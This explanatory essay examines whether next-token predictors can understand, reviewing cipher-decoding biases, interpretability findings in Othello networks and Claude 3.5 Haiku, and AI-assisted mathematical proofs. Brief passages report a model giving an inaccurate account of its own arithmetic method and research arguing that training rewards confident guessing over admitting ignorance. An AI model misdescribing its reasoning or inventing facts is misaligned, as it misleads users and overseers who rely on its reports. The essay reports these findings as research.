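The history of a species can also explain its weaknesses. People are prone to back pain partly because their skeleton derives from that of four-legged animals. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this comparison to predict where language models will make mistakes. They reason that a model shaped by autoregression, which means predicting each token from the ones before it, should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

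One such task is decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so every message has exactly one correct decoding. The researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the words to get improbable sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the improbable ones.

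McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the cipher text fits the answer, and the second is how common the answer is in general. If a model decoded the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second wouldn't matter. A model that decodes imprecisely gives wrong answers some chance. Suppose the cipher text fits the right sentence 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common. Then the wrong sentence comes out five times as probable. If the cipher text fit the right sentence 1,000 times as well, the right sentence would be ten times as probable. GPT-4 made errors of this kind, such as changing "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" into a sentence about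 Annabeth and Prophetic Users.

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), found the same general effects across five models.

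OpenAI's o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, gave the researchers a chance to see whether different training would remove the effect. They report the results in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024):

| Task | Model | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
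| Decoding a shift cipher | o1 | 92% | 47% |

o1 did much better but was still sensitive to probability. Its improvement was larger on rare tasks. It made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though it used far more intermediate tokens. On harder tests, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks returned. For example, o1 sorted lists of words that all began with "i" more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse.

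Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested language models on ciphers of nonsense words, so that the models couldn't rely on meaning to decode them. With a shift of three letters, GPT-4o decoded all of the English examples but only 28% of the nonsense ones. When asked to write a program for the task, it produced correct code every time. QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model, decoded none of the nonsense. It often treated its answers as possible mistakes because they weren't English, and kept going until it ran out of tokens. Musawi and Lu could try DeepSeek's R1 on only one nonsense example. It decoded the text but failed all five attempts to encode it, four of them because it swapped two letters.

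These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show what current models can do. They are good evidence that pretraining affects a model's performance even on tasks that look nothing like prediction. McCoy and colleagues note that a task can be harder for language models than others without being impossible. The low scores also count against the view that the models had learned only which words go together. A sentence like the one about the jungle of dogs practically never occurs in normal text, so a system that relied only on common word sequences would get almost none of these right. GPT-4 got 13% right, so it had partly learned the cipher.

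Sutskever now puts more weight on the models' weaknesses. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his earlier claim that predicting well enough requires understanding, since a model may not yet predict well enough, or may need far more text than a person to learn to do so.

### Whether predicting text is a goal

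Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objected to the training task in a 2025 interview with Patel. For Sutton, intelligence is about achieving goals in the world, and predicting text is not such a goal because the model's prediction doesn't change the next token in the training document. Sutton argues that a model trained this way learns what people would say, and that this is different from learning what would happen if it acted.

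If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, their case histories will link the drug with death even if it helps. A model trained on those histories could predict them well and still give bad advice. Someone who could decide at random which patients get the drug would discover that it works. People have run many such trials and published the results, so a model can learn about the effects of actions from text without acting. But the model depends on people having asked the right questions, and it can't check anything for itself.

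Patel replied in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation learning is "just short horizon RL" (reinforcement learning), with episodes one token long. The comparison is partly right, because if a model earned a point each time the token it chose matched the document, reinforcement learning would also make the correct token more probable. But the reply doesn't address Sutton's main complaint, because in a one-token episode the model's choice still doesn't affect what it reads next.

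Patel also argues, more persuasively, that even if imitation isn't enough, it can give a model a starting point for learning by trial and error. Sutton doesn't dismiss language models entirely. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence and that they lack the ability to keep learning from experience.

### Whether post-training changes the argument

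Developers already use pretraining as a starting point in this way. When a model trains on problems whose answers software can check, its reward depends on what it writes. If it can run code, what it reads next also depends on its actions. Sutton's objection to text prediction therefore applies to pretraining but not to this later stage. However, the weights of a deployed chatbot don't change as it works.

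Kelsey Piper says in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that models with only pretraining are nothing like today's models. Hussain and colleagues agree that it is now often false to call models "only trained to predict", but add that pretraining still accounted for the vast majority of the data and computation as of 2025.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a useful test case because its training was simple. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), developers took a pretrained model and applied only reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the right format. During training, the model's responses grew longer and it began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait". *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics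 contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

According to Astral Codex Ten, some of Piper's readers objected that such training only adds extra layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He says reasoning models are language models with more specific training, and "there is no extra magic". His working hypothesis is that they perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. If so, reinforcement learning teaches a model to produce text that looks like worked steps, which makes it more likely to retrieve a correct answer.

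Starting post-training from a predictor doesn't make the resulting ability shallow, although the traces of probability in o1 show that the starting point matters. If R1-Zero's base model could already do the mathematics and reinforcement learning only made it do so dependably, then predicting text had taught it the mathematics, which the sceptic denied. If reinforcement learning created the ability instead, then the system had learned something from a task other than predicting text. Either way, the sceptic still has to show that what the model learned is shallow, and the order of the training stages isn't evidence of that.

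Kambhampati's hypothesis tries to explain how the models find their answers. The hardest cases for it are problems that nobody had solved before. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, so the model had no finished solution to retrieve. AGI Friday describes the proof as applying an idea from a different subfield. Kambhampati could say that the model retrieved the idea and fitted it to the problem. That may be right, but human mathematicians often solve problems this way too, and people call it reasoning.

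## What has been found inside trained models

Kambhampati's idea that models retrieve approximate answers is a claim about what happens inside them, which correct answers alone seldom confirm or refute. Interpretability research examines those internal computations, and much of it is about whether models use only "surface statistics". *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes these as a long list of correlations that don't reflect a causal model of the process generating the text. A system that had only these correlations might predict "umbrella" after "rain" without representing anything about the weather.

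### Reading and changing internal states

A network's activations are the numbers that each layer computes for a token. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. They train it on examples with known answers and test it on new ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only computes weighted sums of the activations.

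If a probe succeeds, the information is somewhere in the activations, but the network may not use it. Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, so a probe trained on its activations can beat chance. A complicated probe may also compute the answer itself. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models struggled to use meanings that appeared only in the prompt, even when their activations encoded those meanings. Leading reasoning models could use them, but not reliably.

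A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use, just as a speedometer's needle shows a car's speed without controlling it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. If they alter the activations so that a probe reads "singular" instead of "plural", and the model switches from "are" to "is", then those activations help determine the verb. A specific change that the researchers predicted is much better evidence than general disruption, since almost any large edit will damage the output somehow.

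### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of moves such as "E3". The data contained no board and no rules, so the model had to learn even which squares are next to each other.

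After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Their best nonlinear probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network.

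For the intervention, the researchers picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe classified its disc as the other colour, and let the network finish its prediction. They compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones as errors. The model made 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. They repeated this with boards that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have memorised which moves follow them, and the average was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the adjustment.

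Linear probes did poorly in this study, with error rates above 20%, which left some doubt about how much of the board the nonlinear probes were computing themselves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network represents discs as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time. Adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves about as precisely as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors against a baseline of 2.72. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can compute little itself, and its accuracy is good evidence that the network had already computed the board.

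Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the full board right. They suggest that a shortcut may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Yet editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

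This result counts against the view that training on form alone can't produce a model of what lies behind the form. Like Bender and Koller's octopus, the network never saw what the symbols referred to, yet it learned to represent how the discs were arranged. But Othello is a very favourable case. A list of moves determines the board completely, whereas a news story leaves out nearly everything about the events it describes. The rules of Othello also never change, and 20 million games is a lot of data for a vocabulary of 60 moves.

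### Combining two facts and planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model trained on ordinary text, which Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in such a network tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the network out of 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often matches a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers traced how features promoted or suppressed one another for a given prompt, then tested what they found by changing the same features in the original model.

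The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found a memorised shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", but they also found a two-step path, in which "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which the shortcut wouldn't explain.

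In another experiment, on rhyme, the model followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped to promote "like", an earlier word that leads towards the rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. With "green" injected after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

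So although the model outputs one token at a time, its choice of a token can depend on a word it will write several tokens later. Bachmann and Nagarajan's small networks did not learn to look ahead in their path task, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to do so for rhymes. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other language models.

The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the planning. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The experiments show that a language model can combine facts and plan ahead internally, but they don't show how often it does.

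### Counting characters to predict a line break

Some documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. A line break is itself a token, so predicting where a line will end is next-token prediction. To do this, a model has to work out whether the next word fits, which is difficult because tokens don't record how many characters they contain.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. Suppose the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" makes 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" makes 51, so the model should start a new line. It learned to do this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, and usually gets the breaks right by the third line of a text.

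The network's early layers estimate the number of characters in the line so far. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lie along a twisting curve that spans only about six dimensions. The researchers explain this curve as a compromise between a straight line, where the counts would be too close together to tell apart unless some activations were enormous, and a separate dimension for every count, which would be wasteful.

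The network has a similar curve for the width of earlier lines. Some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that they match when the count is slightly below the width, meaning that the line is nearly full. Several heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a good estimate of the space left. Later layers compare that estimate with the length of the likely next word.

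Replacing the activations for one count with those for another changed whether the model predicted a break. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. The researchers also used the mechanism to find inputs that fool the model. Two @ signs in a row often act as a separator in records of changes to computer code, and some of the heads respond to them there. Inserting the signs into the ordinary sentence about aluminum drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction came mainly from code.

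Astral Codex Ten cites this study as evidence for its distinction between a model's training and its inner workings, and the study does support that distinction. The model has to calculate the number of characters in sentences it has never seen, and knowing which words tend to follow which doesn't provide that number. However, Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that models do well, and they didn't study how the model handles uncertainty in its count or combines the widths of several earlier lines. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models. They found such curves when a quantity could be computed locally from the tokens, but the representations were more complicated or incoherent when the model had to combine information from different positions.

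### Arithmetic by clocks and rules of thumb

Arithmetic gives a sharper test, because mathematicians know exactly what a general method looks like. Much of the early work used modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2. According to the review of earlier research by Lindsey and colleagues, Liu and colleagues discovered that small transformers learn to arrange the numbers in a circle. Nanda, working with a different group, proposed that the networks then add by combining angles, a method that researchers named the Clock algorithm. It can use the formula:

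cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of both 60° and 300°. The matching formula for the sine rules out 300°, so the answer is 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The method works for any pair of numbers, including pairs missing from the training data. Zhong and colleagues found that some transformers use a different method, which they called Pizza.

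Nikankin and colleagues concluded that larger language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" and not a single coherent algorithm. Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers and promote certain answers, and the combined effect of many neurons produces the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, found that language models use a version of the Clock algorithm as one mechanism among others.

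In Lindsey and colleagues' own example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a method closer to rules of thumb, using two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used a memorised table of single-digit sums to get the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its own method is therefore poor evidence about that method.

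The rule for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the rule with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

These findings show that a model can add correctly without having learned the standard algorithm. They don't support the surface statistics view, though, because rules about size and last digits are rules about numbers, and the same rule can help with a sum, a table or a citation. But each rule may cover only some cases, so a model that adds short numbers correctly may still fail on long ones.

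### Good predictions from a poor map

A model can also predict well while having a badly wrong picture of its subject. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) describes two such results by Vafa and colleagues. In 2024 they found that transformers trained on routes through a city predicted the next step almost perfectly but had incoherent internal maps of the city. In 2025 they found that models trained on the paths of planets didn't recover Newtonian mechanics.

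If nearly all journeys follow a few main roads, a model can learn the usual turns without learning how the side streets connect, and the gap may not matter until a main road closes. People could predict the motion of the planets accurately before they could explain it. Johannes Kepler published his description of elliptical orbits in 1609, almost eighty years before Newton's theory of gravity. The orbit result fits the distinction that Chomsky and colleagues draw between prediction and explanation.

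The difference from Othello may lie partly in the data. Random games lead to many strange positions, so a model with an incoherent board would soon predict illegal moves. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, where players choose moves to win. Its internal board was less accurate, with the best probe wrong 9.4% of the time. This version also had far less data, about 140,000 games including those set aside for testing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

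Neither of Vafa and colleagues' experiments used ordinary text. The evidence from ordinary text in 2026 includes a positive result from *Entity tracking emerges*. Entity tracking means following the changing states of people and things, such as who is holding a key after it has changed hands several times. The study found that models with fewer than a billion weights could do this in natural stories better than people could.

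### How much word associations explain

Several well-known claims about world models rely only on probes. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the location of a place, or the year a historical figure died, from the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They took the probes' success as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test without a language model. In place of activations, Barenholtz used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The vectors for a name with several words are simply averaged. A second version used a separate vector for each Wikipedia entry, so that two places with the same name had different vectors. In these results, R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for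 predictions no better than always giving the average:

| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error in location | R² for year of death | Median error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vectors for Wikipedia entries | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
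| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The language models beat the averaged word vectors mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Word associations could do this too, since places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours. A real map should also place towns correctly within a country. Every method did poorly at this, although Llama 2 did best. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, no method could locate places on that continent.

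The same approach worked for emotions. In one test, each story had to convey an emotion without naming it. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of cases, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even without the word "desperate", a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest contains many words that often appear near that word.

Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models, and says that experiments which change a model's activations are outside the scope of the comparison. Even without that exclusion, the comparison wouldn't undermine the Othello result, because averaging the moves in a game discards their order, and the colours of the discs depend on that order. The comparison does show that a successful probe without an intervention is weak evidence for a map or a concept. It is also evidence against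 Bender and Koller's view of how little text reveals. If counts of neighbouring words are enough to place most cities roughly where they belong, text carries a good deal of information about the world, even for a system that does no reasoning.

### Whether models use only surface statistics

The claim that next-token predictors can learn only "surface statistics" is false in the sense that Li and colleagues gave that phrase. The Othello network's moves depend on an internal board, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas depends partly on an internal step for Texas. In both cases researchers changed the internal state and got the output they had predicted. A sceptic could widen "surface statistics" to cover any pattern a model can learn from text. The internal board would then count as surface statistics too, and learning only surface statistics would no longer mean lacking anything that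 critics have said models lack.

The more modest claim that models often rely on shortcuts and partial knowledge still holds. The Othello network seems to use shortcuts late in the game, and the Texas step operates alongside a more direct route to the answer. The experiments also do not show what share of a chatbot's answers comes from each kind of process. Researchers tend to pick tasks simple enough to trace, and the most detailed studies concern a model from 2024.

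"World model" can also mean much more than anything found so far. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, says that AI lacks "a commonsense grasp and flowing awareness of how the world works". Finding an accurate representation of an Othello board inside a model refutes the argument that a system trained on sequences could not represent what produced them, but it doesn't refute Vallor's claim.

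### From a mechanism to a mental state

Finding a mechanism in a model also doesn't settle whether the model understands. Gilestro thinks such evidence makes it much harder to call a model's behaviour mere mimicry, but allows that a sceptic can accept that models have internal representations and still deny that these have any real connection to the world. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals flexibly in new situations, as Gilestro defines it, a mechanism matters because it helps to predict how a model will do on new cases. For example, a model that counts characters should handle line widths that were rare in its training data, while one that has memorised common line endings should not.

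Cappelen and Dever believe that language models have minds but doubt that interpretability can reveal them. In their view, finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state.

To show that it isn't necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a complete set of grammatical rules but usually relies on quick shortcuts when talking. Now and then the brain checks the shortcuts against the rules and corrects them. Cappelen and Dever say that this speaker is following the rules, although someone who examined the brain during a conversation would find only the shortcuts. They add that the rules needn't be in the speaker's head at all, since other people could make the corrections. By this reasoning, Claude 3.5 Haiku might count as following the rules of addition even though no part of it carries the 1.

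This makes it hard to prove from a model's internals that it isn't reasoning, but the internals are still relevant. Cappelen and Dever argue that a correct answer to a complex question is normally a sign of reasoning. Their example is the number of ways four runners can finish a race with exactly one tie, between two of them. There are six possible pairs and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners, which makes 36 outcomes. They accept that a model that had memorised "36" would be an exception, and interpretability could help detect such memorisation.

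Cappelen and Dever's argument against sufficiency concerns labels. Suppose researchers find the image that most strongly activates some part of a network, and it looks to them like a dog's snout. The network contains only numbers, and the researchers supply the label "snout". Cappelen and Dever compare this to discovering that neurons in the shape of Argentina light up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. That wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

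The objection works well against labels that rest only on what activates a feature, but it is weaker against interventions. The shape of the neurons gives no reason to expect that altering them would change what the person says about Argentina. The label "Texas", however, led to the correct prediction that replacing Texas with California would change "Austin" to "Sacramento". The label therefore describes this state's role in the model's computation. Whether that role is enough for the state to be about Texas depends on what makes any state, in a network or a brain, be about something, which philosophers dispute.

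## Limits predicted from the mechanism, and what happened

The limit claim is that no next-token predictor can do certain tasks. Several of its defenders named such tasks, so anyone can compare their predictions with what later models did. The most useful predictions follow from how the models work and apply to future models as well as the one the author tried.

### Sums, a pushed table and a stubborn man

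Bender and Koller made the clearest prediction, in an appendix to their 2020 paper. They had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They concluded that the problem was too hard for GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only from text.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year, was a language model with no post-training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right when its prompt included some solved examples. It got 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about 9% of five-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of the answers.

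Scott Alexander had looked at GPT-2 a year earlier and predicted the opposite. In a post quoted in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), he guessed that GPT-2 would fail to add 4,008 and 2,006, but that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computation would learn the pattern in sentences about sums. Alexander and the two linguists agreed about the training objective but disagreed about how much a program could learn from it.

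Chatbots now also give sensible advice to someone facing a bear. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, because web pages contain plenty of advice about bears, while the octopus in their thought experiment had overheard only two islanders.

LeCun made a similar prediction in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) points out that a year later GPT-4 could easily reason about such cases. LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone had written the fact down, but a model can learn what happens to things that rest on other things from what people write about trays, carts and moving trains. His wider point, that text is a poor source of physical skill,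 doesn't depend on this example.

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote in their 2023 essay that a program might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. ChatGPT already read the sentence correctly when readers tried it.

They also said that these programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on versions altered in unnatural ways, such as by shuffling the words or placing a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. The linguist Tim Hunter has objected that the experiment didn't compare the right pairs of languages, so it doesn't show that the models share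 the human preference for rules based on phrases. The result still counts against the essay's claim that these models have no preferences at all.

### Predictions that came true

Some predictions from the mechanism have proved correct. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that models would make more mistakes when the right answer is improbable text, and both GPT-4 and o1 did.

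Letter counting is another example. Chatbots used to say that "strawberry" contains two r's. Tokens don't record how a word is spelled, so a model has to learn the spelling from other text. Writing the letters out separately, so that each becomes its own token, should therefore help. But tokenization doesn't fully explain the errors. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu et al., 2024) reports that models could usually recognise which letters a word contains, but often miscounted letters that occur more than once. How common the word or its tokens were made little difference. The problem with spelling comes from splitting text into tokens. A model that predicted one character at a time would still be a next-token predictor in every other respect, and its input would include every letter.

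*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical basis for predicting that language models will invent facts. The prediction concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They assume that the model's probabilities match how often it is right, which pretraining encourages. A chatbot can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but they argue that later training and testing reward guessing instead.

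### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Contest mathematics was still a good example for sceptics in early 2025. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues (2025) gave leading models that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems within hours of the problems' release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks for its proofs, and the other models earned less than 5%. In July, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. DeepMind's system had won silver the year before, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language for it.

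In 2026 models moved on to problems that nobody had solved:

| Result | System | What people contributed | How others checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medals, July 2025 | Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Google supplied example solutions and general hints | Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 | An internal OpenAI model, running as about 10,000 agents | Staff organised the search; others dispute the credit | Lean, a proof-checking language |
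| Exponent of matrix multiplication, October and November 2026 | An internal OpenAI model | OpenAI credits the paper only to itself | Lean, for the exponent; outsiders also rebuilt the proof |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, November 2026 | A start-up's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model | The start-up built the system | Lean, and experts who worked through the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | An unreleased Claude model | A mathematician guided it for months | Lean, with several independent checkers |

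The matrix result concerns the operation in the slogan "just matrix multiplication". Schoolbook multiplication of two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. OpenAI proved that the exponent for very large matrices is exactly 9/4, so the best method takes about n^2.25 steps, not the n² that had long been hoped for. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company attributed the faster method to an unnamed internal model. By late October, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written an *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). The November paper added the proof that no method can do better. A group called Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through two checkers written in different programming languages, as described in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element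 distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

Under the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, now a theorem, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. Human experts have since understood the argument.

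The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simplified version. If each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others, one could estimate the number of primes up to n. The hypothesis says that the actual number differs from this estimate by no more than a normal statistical error, roughly the square root of n. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code.

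A program that accepts a 17-million-line proof might have a bug, or the proof might be of a different statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out both problems. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file, and two tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

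The checks don't explain the argument. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, conclude that such work isn't proof, because a proof has to give people insight. The Aaronson–Ambainis result meets that definition, since experts understand it. So does an earlier result, which confined certain zeros of a function central to the Riemann hypothesis to within 3/8 of the line where the hypothesis places them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked that proof. The philosophers' definition therefore doesn't separate machine proofs from human ones, though it may exclude the Riemann proof until someone understands it.

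### How much of the work the models did

These results count against the claimed limit only to the extent that a language model produced them. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that current AI could have proved the hypothesis alone. He credits Alpöge's guidance over several months, as well as Lean and the two million lines of mathematics in Mathlib.

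Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, supports Marcus on the first point. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas combine in a simplified setting, saw that they might combine in the real problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation there. But he also says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Their argument is based on one that works in a related setting, and it needed a substitute for something that is hard to find among whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led them to try a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge expects this length to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of such moments. By his account, Claude contributed important ideas as well as labour, although he helped choose the direction.

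Other results needed less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between Alpöge's months with Claude and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. It is harder to judge how much guidance went into the Navier–Stokes proof, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, summarises OpenAI's account. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and a coding agent passed useful findings between them. The agents had a proposed solution after 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has asked whether private sessions that he and Alpöge had with an OpenAI tool informed that work.

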